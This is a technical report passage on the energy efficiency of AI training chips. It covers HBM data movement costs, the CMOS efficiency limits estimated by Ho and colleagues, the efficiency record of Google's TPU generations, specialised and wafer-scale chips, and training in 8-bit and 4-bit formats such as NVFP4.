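Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 BF16 matrices takes 137 billion FLOP. According to the 7 nm figures, a BF16 multiplication and an FP32 addition together use 0.59 pJ, or 0.30 pJ per FLOP. Fetching a byte from HBM uses 44 pJ.

Chips compute the result of a matrix multiplication in square blocks and hold each block's running totals close to the multipliers. In a block b numbers wide, every number fetched from HBM takes part in b multiply-adds, which gives b/2 FLOP per byte. If the chip instead fetched both inputs from HBM for every multiply-add, it would move four bytes for two FLOP, and memory access would use 88 pJ per FLOP, about 300 times as much as the arithmetic.

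| Reuse on the chip | FLOP per byte | Arithmetic (pJ per FLOP) | HBM (pJ per FLOP) | Total (pJ per FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.30 | 88 | 88 |
| Blocks of 128 × 128 | 64 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Blocks of 512 × 512 | 256 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Each matrix crosses only once | 1,365 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

The whole multiplication takes 12 joules without reuse and 0.045 joules with the most reuse possible. Arithmetic and HBM access use the same amount of energy when the blocks are about 300 numbers wide.

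Data read from on-chip memory also has to be reused. Without reuse, reading both inputs from even the small memory in the 7 nm table would take 1.9 pJ per FLOP, six times the energy of the arithmetic. Google's TPUs therefore pass each number along a grid of multipliers and, according to Jouppi, use it more than 100 times.

At the National Academies workshop, Vivienne Sze of MIT said that moving data takes far more energy than computing in AI, while Dally said that most of the energy now goes into computation. The model shows how both can be right about different workloads. Training multiplies large matrices and is towards the bottom of the table. A chip that writes text for a single user, one token at a time, uses each weight once per token and is near the top. *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System* (2016) made a similar point about specialised chips in general, which save a lot of energy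 only if the memory stays mostly idle.

Speed and energy can also respond differently to the same change. A chip can hide the delay of fetching data by calculating at the same time, but it still uses energy for both. Verhelst and colleagues conclude that arithmetic can limit a chip's speed while memory limits its energy efficiency.

Calculations like these give a lower bound on energy use. At its rated power and peak speed, the H100 uses 0.71 pJ per FLOP, about 1.5 times the total for 512 × 512 blocks, even though NVIDIA makes it on a newer process than 7 nm. The gap is much wider on a poorly used chip. *FCDC* (2026) measured an NVIDIA A40 running the attention step of a language model and found that it used 20 to 1,800 times the energy predicted from arithmetic and HBM, mainly because the GPU draws about 70 watts even when idle.

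### How far conventional chips can go

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how much improvement remains. CMOS is the transistor technology in practically all digital chips. They start from Landauer's principle, which holds that erasing one bit of information must release at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. (The paper prints 4 × 10^−21, which is kT without the ln 2, but the slip is small next to the other uncertainties.)

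A transistor working at that energy would make constant errors, because random thermal motion could flip it. Reliable switching needs something like 10 to 350 times as much. Ho and colleagues multiply the energy per switch by the number of switches in an operation, then add the energy to charge the wires:

energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × V²)

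They estimate a range for each input.

| Input | Range | Midpoint on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 J | 1.7 × 10^−19 J |
| Switches, and wires charged, per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^−11 to 2 × 10^−10 F | 6.3 × 10^−11 F |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | 49 nm |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 0.24 V |

The low figure of 30 switches comes from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at a time. The high figure allows ten times as many transistors for control and other overhead, with almost all of them switching.

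At the midpoints of the ranges, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules, and the limit is 9 × 10^15 FLOP per joule. Ho and colleagues instead draw random values from the ranges many times and get a typical result of 4.7 × 10^15. Their figure is lower because in most draws either the transistors or the wires use a lot of energy and account for most of the total. It is still only about 1/2,500 of the efficiency that Landauer's principle would allow for a circuit with 30 switches.

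This limit is for 4-bit operations, while the H100's 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule is for 16-bit ones. Under the square law, a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so Ho and colleagues divide their limit by 16 before comparing the two. This gives 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule in FP16 and a remaining gain of about 207 times. Without the conversion, the gain would appear to be more than 3,000 times. EPRI summarises Ho and colleagues' result as 50 to 1,000 times, with a median of 200. That range covers roughly one standard deviation either side, so by the paper's own uncertainty estimate there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that the true value lies outside it.

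The factor of 16 is open to doubt, because wires and adders don't follow the square law. Rubin is only 8.75 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. With that ratio instead of 16, the H100's remaining gain would be about 380-fold.

Unless memory uses much less energy, most of the 200-fold gain would never reach a training run. Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leave out trips to HBM. At their limit, a 16-bit operation would use 3.4 fJ. At today's 44 pJ per byte, HBM would use as much energy as the arithmetic even if the chip did 13,000 FLOP for every byte transferred. Reaching that ratio takes blocks 26,000 numbers wide and about 2.7 gigabytes of running totals on the chip.

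### Years of headroom

If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the time until it reaches the limit is

years = ln(remaining gain) / ln(1 + annual growth)

| Remaining gain | 26% a year | 40% a year | 52% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50× | 17 years | 12 years | 9 years |
| 200× | 23 years | 16 years | 13 years |
| 1,000× | 30 years | 21 years | 16 years |

Counting from the H100 in 2022, the shortest of these periods would end around 2031. But it relies on EPRI's 52% annual growth rate, which includes a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit training, while the 50-fold gain is for a fixed format. At EPRI's 33% rate for hardware alone, a 50-fold gain would take 14 years. EPRI concludes that the limit doesn't matter for the next five years, which seems right, though it adds that progress could slow well before it stops.

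The efficiency of 16-bit arithmetic has grown by only about 12% a year since the H100, a sign that progress is already slowing. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing of transistors shrinks from 48 to 38 nm by 2037 and the supply voltage falls from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts. Together these changes would cut the energy of charging wires by a factor of only 1.7. The midpoint estimates would require a factor of more than 100, including a drop in supply voltage to about a quarter of a volt.

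Chips at such low voltages would be slow, and buyers have had little reason to want them. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity over five years at $3,000. A developer that halves the chip's speed to save power loses far more in hardware value than it saves on electricity. The trade-off would change for a developer that can afford more chips but can't get a larger grid connection.

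In 2023, Dally saw several orders of magnitude of improvement left but said progress was getting harder. At the workshop a year later, he said most of the gains from number formats and complex instructions had already been made. He expected little from smaller transistors and looked to sparsity for the next gains.

### Computing with other physics

The CMOS limit applies to digital chips that store bits as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and dissipate the energy of each switch. A machine that differs in any one of these ways could in principle be more efficient than the limit allows, but large-scale training would be a demanding test of such a machine.

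In-memory computing does the arithmetic inside the memory array, so the weights don't have to be moved. Verhelst and colleagues find that this works very well while the weights stay in place, but loses much of its advantage if the array has to keep loading new ones. Training changes every weight at each step, but it uses each weight for thousands of tokens between changes, so the rewriting doesn't necessarily eliminate the advantage. Capacity is a bigger problem. The memory array in *Balancing FP8 Computation Accuracy and Efficiency on Digital CIM* holds about 6,000 bits, while the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 3.2 trillion even in FP8. IBM has a brain-inspired prototype that the National Academies proceedings describe as extremely efficient but limited to smaller models.

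Analogue chips represent numbers as continuous voltages or currents and can add them by joining wires. However, converting the results back to digital form uses energy, and noise limits the chips' precision. This limit makes analogue chips harder to use for training than for inference. Dally told the workshop that lowering precision is also harder for training on digital chips.

Optical links would reduce the energy used to move data, but not the energy used for arithmetic. Sending data through a fibre takes about the same energy at any distance, whereas the energy needed to send it through a wire grows with the wire's length. Miloš Popovic of Ayar Labs, which develops such links, reported a 20-fold improvement in energy efficiency from experiments with optically connected GPUs. The proceedings don't identify the workload, so the figure can't be applied to a training run. Popovic expected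 manufacturing to need two to three years from late 2024 before optical links had a large effect.

Reversible computing is the only one of these approaches that could get below Landauer's limit, which applies to operations that erase information. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to run backwards and recovers most of the charge on its wires for reuse. Keeping its signals synchronized would require a substantial redesign of the chip, and Ho and colleagues leave open whether reversible computing is feasible.

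## The record of chips built for neural networks

Google has designed its own neural network chips for more than a decade, and its TPUs provide the longest public record of a single chip family. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), written by four Google employees, reports that the chips' peak performance per watt rose 29-fold between 2017 and 2025. A narrower number format accounts for a factor of 2 of that gain, and smaller transistors for roughly another factor of 3. The remaining factor of about 5 comes from better design and everything else.

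### How a TPU saves energy

A general-purpose processor multiplies two lists of numbers in a loop. For each pair, it decodes instructions, updates a counter, checks whether the loop has finished, and jumps back to the start. *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) describes these steps as partly wasted effort because only the multiplication matters.

TPUs avoid most of this work with a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that each hold one weight. Inputs move left to right through the grid, one cell per clock cycle, while running totals move down. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, and a 2 × 2 grid holds the weights 3 and 4 in its top row and 5 and 6 in its bottom row. The column totals are then 1×3 + 2×5 = 13 and 1×4 + 2×6 = 16.

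| Clock cycle | Work in the grid | Finished result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top left computes 1×3 = 3, passes the 3 down and the input 1 to the right | |
| 2 | Bottom left adds 2×5 to the 3; top right computes 1×4 = 4 and passes it down | 13 |
| 3 | Bottom right adds 2×6 to the 4 | 16 |

A 2 × 2 array reads each input from memory once and uses it twice. The 128 × 128 array in TPU v2 uses each input 128 times, so it does 16,384 multiply-adds per cycle while reading only 128 new inputs. The weights stay in place while thousands of tokens pass through.

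Instructions use little energy by comparison. TPU v2's instructions are unusually long, at 322 bits, but by Dally's figures, even if each used ten times the energy of an ordinary one, it would add only about 1% to the energy of 16,384 multiply-adds.

A large array wastes capacity when a model doesn't fit it. A layer 130 numbers wide needs two passes through an array 128 wide, and the second pass leaves 126 of the 128 columns idle. Developers therefore tend to choose layer sizes that are multiples of the array's width, which is a simple form of co-design.

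TPUs also manage memory differently from ordinary processors, which keep recently used data in caches and check on every access whether the data they need is there. In a TPU, the compiler (the software that translates a model into instructions) plans data transfers in advance, and a separate circuit copies data from HBM into on-chip memory while the multipliers work on earlier data. This works because the steps of a neural network are mostly predictable.

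Google introduced BF16 with TPU v2, which Jouppi and colleagues describe as the first neural network accelerator to depart from the standard floating-point formats. Google chose the format because it had found that neural networks need range more than precision. TPUs multiply in BF16 and add in FP32. At the 7 nm energies in the previous section, such a multiply-add uses 0.59 pJ, while one done entirely in FP32 uses 1.69 pJ, or 2.9 times as much. BF16 also halves the number of bits moved for each input.

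### TPU v1 and the figure of 30

Google announced the first TPU in May 2016. It could run trained models but not train them, and it multiplied 8-bit integers. *Batch Size Influence on Performance of Graphic and Tensor Processing Units* (2018) calculates that the TPU's 256 × 256 array, running at 700 MHz, did 92 trillion operations a second.

*In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017) is the source of Google's often repeated claim that this chip had 30 times the performance per watt of contemporary GPUs and 80 times that of CPUs. The paper compares TPU servers with servers built on NVIDIA's K80 GPU and Intel's Haswell CPU. The figures depend on whether the calculation includes the host server's power.

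| TPU v1 compared with | Host server included | Host server subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA K80 GPU | 14–16× | 25–29× |
| Intel Haswell CPU | 17–34× | 41–83× |

Google used the figures in the right-hand column to justify the project internally. The left-hand figures better reflect what a data centre has to power, since a TPU can't run without a host.

The K80 and TPU v1 are both 28 nm chips, so transistor size doesn't explain the gap between them. Much of the gap comes from the number format. GPUs of that time had no 16-bit circuits, so the K80 had to use FP32. At 7 nm energies, an 8-bit integer multiplication with a 32-bit integer addition uses 0.10 pJ, a seventeenth of the energy of an FP32 multiply-add.

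NVIDIA's GPUs have since adopted narrower number formats and dedicated matrix circuits too, so the 30-fold advantage no longer holds. It never applied to training.

### Five generations of training chips

Google links its TPU training chips directly to each other in groups called pods. Jouppi and colleagues divide each pod's peak FLOP/s by its TDP and scale the results so that TPU v2 equals 1. The BF16 row for Ironwood shows half their figure of 29.3, because the chip is half as fast in BF16 as in FP8.

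| Chip | Year | Peak teraFLOP/s per chip | Chips per pod | Relative efficiency | Gain over previous chip | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 256 | 1 | | |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 1,024 | 1.8 | 1.8× | 80% |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 4,096 | 4.9 | 2.7× | 40% |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 8,960 | 5.2 | 1.06× | 3% |
| Ironwood, BF16 | 2025 | 2,307 | 9,216 | 14.7 | 2.8× | 68% |
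| Ironwood, FP8 | 2025 | 4,614 | 9,216 | 29.3 | 5.6× | 137% |

Over the eight years, efficiency grew by 40% a year if every chip is measured in BF16, and by 52% a year if Ironwood is measured in FP8 instead. The choice of format affects only the last step, because TPU v5p was no faster in 8 bits than in 16. The 40% rate matches Epoch AI's estimate for leading chips.

The growth rate depends heavily on where the series ends, because there are only five generations and the gains between them are uneven. From TPU v2 to v5p, efficiency grew by 32% a year. In 2024, TPU efficiency appeared to have almost stopped improving, since v5p was only 6% more efficient than v4.

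The design of v5p suggests why. It has the same eight 128 × 128 arrays as v4 and is 1.67 times as fast, so the extra speed must have come from a faster clock. Faster clocks usually need a higher voltage, which raises the energy per operation. Google also gave v5p four times the on-chip memory, 2.3 times the HBM bandwidth and twice the link speed. These additions draw power without adding to peak FLOP/s, but they can raise utilisation, so the 6% may understate the improvement in real training. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several v5p pods.

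Ironwood's 5.6-fold gain has the same limitation, because it compares peak speed at rated power. Google measured a smaller improvement, about 3.7-fold, in carbon emissions from electricity per FLOP.

Google's TPU pods needed more power even as their chips became more efficient. From TPU v2 to Ironwood, a pod's peak performance rose 3,600-fold, or 178% a year (the paper gives "nearly 100%", which doesn't match its own totals). An Ironwood pod has about 36 times as many chips, each 50 times as fast in BF16, and using FP8 doubles the speed again. A pod's rated power rose 123-fold, or 83% a year, close to the yearly doubling that Ostrovsky reports for the largest training runs.

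### The eighth generation

Google announced two more chips in April 2026, TPU 8t for training and TPU 8i for inference. Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, says in his post *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both deliver up to twice the performance per watt of Ironwood. He does not state the number format used for the comparison.

The number format could account for the entire efficiency gain. TPU 8t is the first TPU to support FP4, which doubles the speed of its matrix units, according to Hardwareluxx's *TPU 8t und TPU 8i*. Google's other headline figure, nearly three times the performance per pod, compares FP4 with FP8. ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps* (2026) identifies the 8t pod's 121 exaFLOP/s (10^18 FLOP/s) as an FP4 figure, while Ironwood's 42.5 exaFLOP/s is for FP8. With both pods at the same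 precision, the gain would be about 1.4-fold. If the efficiency claim also compares FP4 with FP8, efficiency in any one format has hardly changed.

Comparing the speeds of TPUs and GPUs doesn't show which are more energy efficient. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy* puts TPU 8t at 12.6 petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) in FP4 and NVIDIA's Rubin at 35, but TPU 8t could still be more efficient if its power rating is low enough.

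Outside tests have begun, but they cover only serving and price. SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) gives the first third-party inference results for Ironwood, which delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than NVIDIA's B200 and B300. All three chips used FP8 to run a model that *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) identifies as Qwen 3.5 397B. Performance per dollar is a poor guide to energy efficiency, because electricity costs so much less than the chip that a seller's discount can easily outweigh a difference in power use.

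### Do the gains come from design or from transistors?

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, argue that specialised chips owe most of their progress to better transistors. They expect design gains to run out as an application matures, because there are only so many ways to map a fixed computation onto a chip. They measure design by what remains after dividing out the transistors:

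chip specialisation return = total gain / gain expected from the chip's physical properties

They estimated the denominator from the datasheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs, then applied the formula to four kinds of chip.

| Application | Total gain | Specialisation return |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mining chips, speed per unit area | 510× | 1.7× |
| Video decoding chips, energy efficiency | 34× | below 1 for the best chips |
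| Games on GPUs, energy efficiency | 4.7–7.5× | 1.0–1.5× |
| Image recognition on FPGAs, energy efficiency | 7× and 14× for two models | up to 6× |

Bitcoin mining is the clearest case. Better transistors account for a 307-fold gain, and the return on chip design did not improve in the last two years of the data. Switching to a different kind of chip, such as from reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) to custom ones, brought a large one-time gain. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, attributes this pattern to miners running a fixed function by brute force, which leaves nothing to optimise after the first sensible design.

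Neural networks did better in these results, with design contributing a several-fold gain. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being young and expected the gains to plateau later. They used TPU v1 to illustrate their concepts but did not test a series of TPUs.

Jouppi and colleagues reply that TPUs have got past this wall, and cite the 3,600-fold growth of the pod. That figure can't settle the dispute, because a factor of 36 comes from connecting more chips, and Fuchs and Wentzlaff ask how much more a designer can get from the same physical resources.

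Their formula is a fairer test when applied to BF16 efficiency. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates how a circuit's power falls as the manufacturing process shrinks. Relative to 12 nm, the estimated power is 1.29 at 16 nm, 0.61 at 7 nm and 0.43 at both 5 nm and 3 nm. TPU v2 is a 16 nm chip and v4 a 7 nm one. Ironwood's process is uncertain, but the estimate is the same for 5 nm and 3 nm.

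| Step | Total gain in BF16 | Smaller transistors | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 to v4, 2017–2021 | 4.9× | 2.1× | 2.3× |
| TPU v4 to Ironwood, 2021–2025 | 3.0× | 1.4× | 2.1× |
| Whole period | 14.7× | 3.0× | 4.9× |

On these estimates, transistors contributed about two-fifths of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Design gains were almost as large in the second four years as in the first. Both results support Jouppi and colleagues' argument, though less strongly than a factor of 3,600 suggests.

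The last column overstates what specialisation achieved. It includes gains from liquid cooling, which Google adopted with TPU v3, and from better memory and packaging, which help any chip. As each TPU became faster, its share of the host processor's power was also spread over more FLOPs. Google publishes only ratios for the pods, so an inefficient first generation would inflate every later figure. The estimate for transistors is also uncertain. If they contributed a 3.8-fold improvement instead of 3.0-fold, they would account for half of the gain.

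FP8 also counts as design in this scheme, because Fuchs and Wentzlaff list low-precision arithmetic among their examples of simplification. Including it raises the design factor to 9.8. This strengthens the case against the accelerator wall up to 2025 but weakens it for later years, because engineers can halve the width of a number only a few more times.

AI probably differs from Bitcoin because AI developers can change the computation. They can use less precise arithmetic or alter the model, as long as the result works about as well, while miners have to compute the exact function that the Bitcoin network prescribes. Further gains from specialisation therefore depend partly on how much developers can change without making models work noticeably worse.

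*Defying Moore* goes further and argues that a specialised 12 nm chip could outperform NVIDIA's 7 nm A100 and 5 nm H100. It calculates that moving a design from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up language models by at most 2.9 times, because smaller transistors don't increase memory bandwidth. Its evidence for the 12 nm design comes from modelling, and these comparisons are of speed rather than energy efficiency.

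### Chips that fix more of the model in silicon

A TPU can run almost any network built from matrix multiplications. Some companies have built less flexible chips, while others have kept that flexibility and changed the size of the chip.

| Design | Example | What the silicon fixes | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General accelerator | TPU, GPU | Matrix arithmetic and number formats | Yes |
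| Transformer-only chip | Etched's Sohu | The transformer architecture | Possible in principle; Etched designed Sohu for inference |
| Single-model chip | Taalas | The architecture and the weights | No |
| Wafer-scale chip | Cerebras | No particular model | Yes |

A transformer is the architecture behind nearly all large language models, and a chip that runs only transformers can drop circuits and instructions that other networks need. But most of a transformer's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which GPUs already do in dedicated circuits. According to the energy figures in the previous section, instruction overhead is already below 10%, so removing all of it would make a chip at most about 1.1 times as efficient.

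Utilisation has more room for improvement because it is still low in large training runs. If chips kept their multipliers busy for twice as much of the time, half as many could do the same run. However, some of the lost time comes from network delays and hardware failures, which would also affect transformer-only chips.

A chip with one model's weights built in can't train that model, because training changes every weight at every step. Its advantage is in serving the model. Fetching a 16-bit weight from HBM uses about 88 pJ, and the multiply-add uses 0.59 pJ. With one user at a time, the chip could therefore use about 150 times less energy for these two operations, because it avoids the fetch. With 100 users at once, each fetched weight is used for 100 tokens, and the advantage shrinks to about 2.5 times.

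Such a chip also has to hold the whole model. Fuchs and Wentzlaff project that a large 5 nm chip could contain 100 billion transistors. At one transistor per bit, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 would fill 32 of these chips before any arithmetic circuits are added. At the National Academies workshop, Sze said that developers often prefer not to hard-code models into hardware because weights and architectures vary so much.

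Cerebras makes a single processor from a whole silicon wafer, which other manufacturers would cut into dozens of chips. *Monad* (2023), a paper on designing accelerators from small chips, says the wafer-scale design has the throughput of a cluster. It also notes that wires between chips in a package can't match on-chip wires in bandwidth or energy per bit. A wafer-scale processor avoids those links between chips and keeps its working memory next to the arithmetic units.

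When a chip trains a model by multiplying large matrices in blocks of 512 × 512, HBM uses 0.17 pJ of the 0.47 pJ per FLOP, so eliminating HBM would improve efficiency only 1.6-fold. Moving data across a wafer also uses energy. At Dally's figure of 100 fJ per bit per millimetre, sending a bit 200 mm uses 20 pJ, almost four times as much as fetching it from HBM. The design therefore saves energy only if the software keeps most data close to where it is needed.

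Cerebras has trained language models on its chips, which can't be done on single-model chips. Memory capacity is the harder problem for frontier models. Cerebras's third-generation wafer has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory, while the 16-bit weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone take up 810 gigabytes. A developer has to spread such a model over many wafers or stream the weights in from outside, which brings back some of the data movement the wafer was meant to avoid.

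### Designing for models that don't exist yet

Jouppi and colleagues estimate that designing, manufacturing and deploying an accelerator takes two to three years. *Defying Moore* gives about 18 months for going from a detailed circuit description to a working chip alone. Software adds to the delay, and Dally told the workshop that a new GPU generally takes one to two years to make an impact.

Models can change faster than that. In 2016, simple layered networks called multilayer perceptrons made up 61% of Google's neural network workload, and transformers did not exist. Transformers accounted for 21% of the workload within 15 months of the December 2017 paper that introduced them, 60% in 2022 and 74% in 2026. Recurrent networks, once the standard choice for language, have fallen below 0.5%. If Google had started designing a chip in 2016 for that year's networks, it would have arrived just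 as the workload was shifting to transformers.

TPU v2 remained useful through the shift to transformers because its main circuit multiplies matrices, whatever network they come from. Google built the chip's most specialised part, the SparseCore, for the large lookup tables of recommendation systems. It uses about 5% of the chip's area and power. During that shift, engineers began using the SparseCore to move data between chips. TPU 8t keeps it, but Hardwareluxx reports that TPU 8i replaces it with a unit designed for that communication.

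Transformers make up 74% of Google's workload, so a transformer-only chip would still leave about a quarter of it to other hardware. Transformers are also changing. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a shift from dense models to mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. This changes both the arithmetic and the traffic between chips. Google kept its long-standing grid of connections for 8t but gave 8i a new network with shorter routes.

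Dally has suggested replacing transformers, wholly or partly, with state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text and need less computation. A general accelerator could benefit from that change, but a chip limited to transformers couldn't.

Google now hedges by building more variants. Vahdat told ITPro that Google began work on the 8t and 8i two years before announcing them, when AI agents were not yet in wide use. By November 2026 it had added two more, making four new TPU systems in a year (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Google also has Gemini's developers in-house to advise on what future models will need. Companies without that access can instead fit the model to existing chips, as DeepSeek did.

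A start-up that fixes more in silicon has to compete with general accelerators that keep improving. If they improve by 40% a year, a one-time advantage of 1.6-fold equals about 17 months of progress, less than the time it takes to bring a chip from design to deployment.

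## Training experiments with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers

Since the H100, most of the growth in chip efficiency has come from circuits for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. Developers benefit from these circuits only if a model trained in those formats learns about as well as one trained in 16 bits. Eight-bit training has met that standard and is now common. In most published 4-bit experiments, the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) ends roughly 1% to 1.5% higher than that of a comparable model trained in 8 or 16 bits, and benchmark scores are similar. Most of these 4-bit models keep about a seventh of their layers in 16 bits. The longest controlled comparison used less than a hundredth of the arithmetic of a frontier training run.

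### Why narrow formats fail without help

The largest FP4 value, 6, is only 12 times the smallest positive value, 0.5. In the E4M3 version of FP8, that ratio is about 230,000. Software therefore has to rescale numbers before rounding them to FP4, usually so that the largest becomes 6. Anything smaller than 1/24 of the largest number then rounds to zero.

Outliers make this worse. Suppose fifteen numbers close to 1 share a scale with a single 30. Scaling the 30 down to 6 also scales the other numbers down to about 0.2, so all fifteen round to zero.

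Rounding also harms training when its errors all go in the same direction. If a scaled gradient equals 0.2 on each of 1,000 steps, rounding to the nearest FP4 value gives zero every time. The weight never moves, even though the scaled gradients add up to 200. Random errors of the same size would largely cancel out.

### Block scaling in MXFP4 and NVFP4

FP8 often needs only one scale factor for a whole table of numbers, but FP4 needs a separate one for each small block. The two block-scaled versions in use are MXFP4, an open industry format, and NVIDIA's NVFP4. Both store each number as a sign and one of the same eight magnitudes.

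| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per block | 32 | 16 |
| Scale for each block | 8-bit power of two | FP8 (E4M3) |
| Scale for the whole table | none | FP32 |
| Storage per number | 4.25 bits | 4.5 bits |

NVIDIA (2025), in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, gives the conversion procedure. The ideal scale for a block is

block scale = largest magnitude in the block / 6

The chip divides every number in the block by this scale and rounds the results to FP4. It also has to round the scale itself. MXFP4 allows only powers of two, and NVIDIA usually rounds up so that no number exceeds 6. NVFP4 can store scales much more finely, but E4M3 stops at 448, so the chip first multiplies all the block scales by

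table factor = (6 × 448) / largest magnitude in the table

which brings the largest of them to exactly 448.

If the largest magnitude in a block is 3.4 and the largest in the whole table is 42, the block's ideal scale is 3.4/6, or 0.567. MXFP4 rounds it up to 1. NVFP4 multiplies it by a table factor of 2,688/42, or 64, which gives 36.3, and stores the nearest E4M3 value, 36. The scale in effect is then 36/64, or 0.5625.

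| Original | MXFP4 stores | MXFP4 result | NVFP4 stores | NVFP4 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 3 | 3.0 | 6 | 3.375 |
| −2.3 | −2 | −2.0 | −4 | −2.25 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.125 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.844 |
| −0.7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.563 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.281 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.281 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.22 in MXFP4 and 0.09 in NVFP4. MXFP4 has the larger error because rounding the scale up to 1 leaves the values 4 and 6 unused. This block is close to the worst case for MXFP4. If the largest number had been 3.0, the ideal scale would have been 0.5, a power of two, and both formats would have given the same results.

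Smaller blocks also limit the error that outliers cause. Suppose the next 16 numbers in the table include a 24. In MXFP4, they share a block with the eight numbers above, so the 24 raises the scale to 4 and five of the eight become zero. In NVFP4, the 24 is in a different block, so it does not affect those eight numbers.

NVFP4 needs slightly more storage to achieve this accuracy. It also needs an extra pass through memory, because the chip has to find the largest number in the table before it can finish any block. The gain in accuracy appears to justify both. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter (8B) model on 1 trillion tokens in each format, and the loss was about 1.5% higher than BF16's with NVFP4 and 2.5% higher with MXFP4. The MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to reach the same loss as the NVFP4 model. Because NVIDIA's chips multiply both formats at the same speed, the extra tokens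 add about 36% to training time and energy.

### NVIDIA's 4-bit training recipe

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips multiply 8-bit matrices at twice the BF16 rate. They multiply 4-bit matrices at four times the BF16 rate on the GB200, which contains B200 GPUs, and at six times on the GB300, which contains B300s. In each layer that it trains in 4 bits, NVIDIA converts the inputs to NVFP4 for the forward multiplication and for the two backward ones, which compute input gradients and weight gradients. With block scaling alone, its models diverged early in training (the loss rose and did not recover), so its recipe adds four measures.

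**Layers in higher precision.** NVIDIA keeps about 15% of the weight layers in BF16, mostly near the end of the network. Training a 1.2B-parameter model was stable when the last four blocks of layers were kept in BF16, but not when the first four were kept in BF16 instead. The last layers had larger rounding errors in their weight gradients. Attention, the embeddings and the output layer also stay in 16 or 32 bits, and the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight.

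These exceptions reduce the possible speed-up. If a share f of the arithmetic runs s times as fast and the rest runs at the BF16 rate, then

speed-up = 1 / (f/s + 1 − f)

With 84% of the arithmetic in 4 bits, training can be at most 2.7 times as fast as in BF16 on the GB200 and 3.3 times as fast on the GB300. Counting attention would lower these limits. An FP8 run with about 5% of its layers in BF16 can be up to 1.9 times as fast as a BF16 run. Moving from 8 to 4 bits therefore speeds up training by at most a factor of about 1.4 on the GB200 and 1.7 on the GB300.

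**Random Hadamard transforms.** A Hadamard transform spreads an outlier over its neighbours by replacing a group of numbers with their sums and differences. For four numbers a, b, c and d, the results are

(a + b + c + d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2, (a − b − c + d)/2

The transform turns (30, 1, −1, 2) into (16, 13, 15, 16). If the chip transforms both inputs of a matrix multiplication, the two transforms cancel and the product stays the same, apart from rounding:

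(A × H) × (Hᵀ × B) = A × B

The transform is "random" because the software first flips the signs of some numbers at random, which makes a regular pattern of outliers less likely to remain after the transform.

Rounding the original four numbers to FP4 with an exact scale gives (30, 0, 0, 2.5). Transforming them, rounding and then reversing the transform gives (29.3, 2.7, −2.7, 2.7). The small numbers are no longer rounded to zero, but the total squared error rises from 2.25 to 6.4. NVIDIA found that the transform helped only when computing weight gradients. It made the 1.2B model worse when used in the other two multiplications, possibly because of a similar trade-off. NVIDIA applies the transform to groups of 16 because groups of 4 increased the loss of a 12B model and groups of 128 were only slightly better.

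**Two-dimensional weight scaling.** The forward pass multiplies along the rows of a weight table, while the backward pass uses the same table with its rows and columns swapped. With 1 × 16 blocks, each weight belongs to a different block in each pass. A weight of 0.9 might become 0.84 in one and 1.0 in the other, so the gradients would be computed for a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction. NVIDIA gives each 16 × 16 square of weights a single scale, which keeps the rounded weights the same in both passes. Activations and gradients keep the finer blocks of 16.

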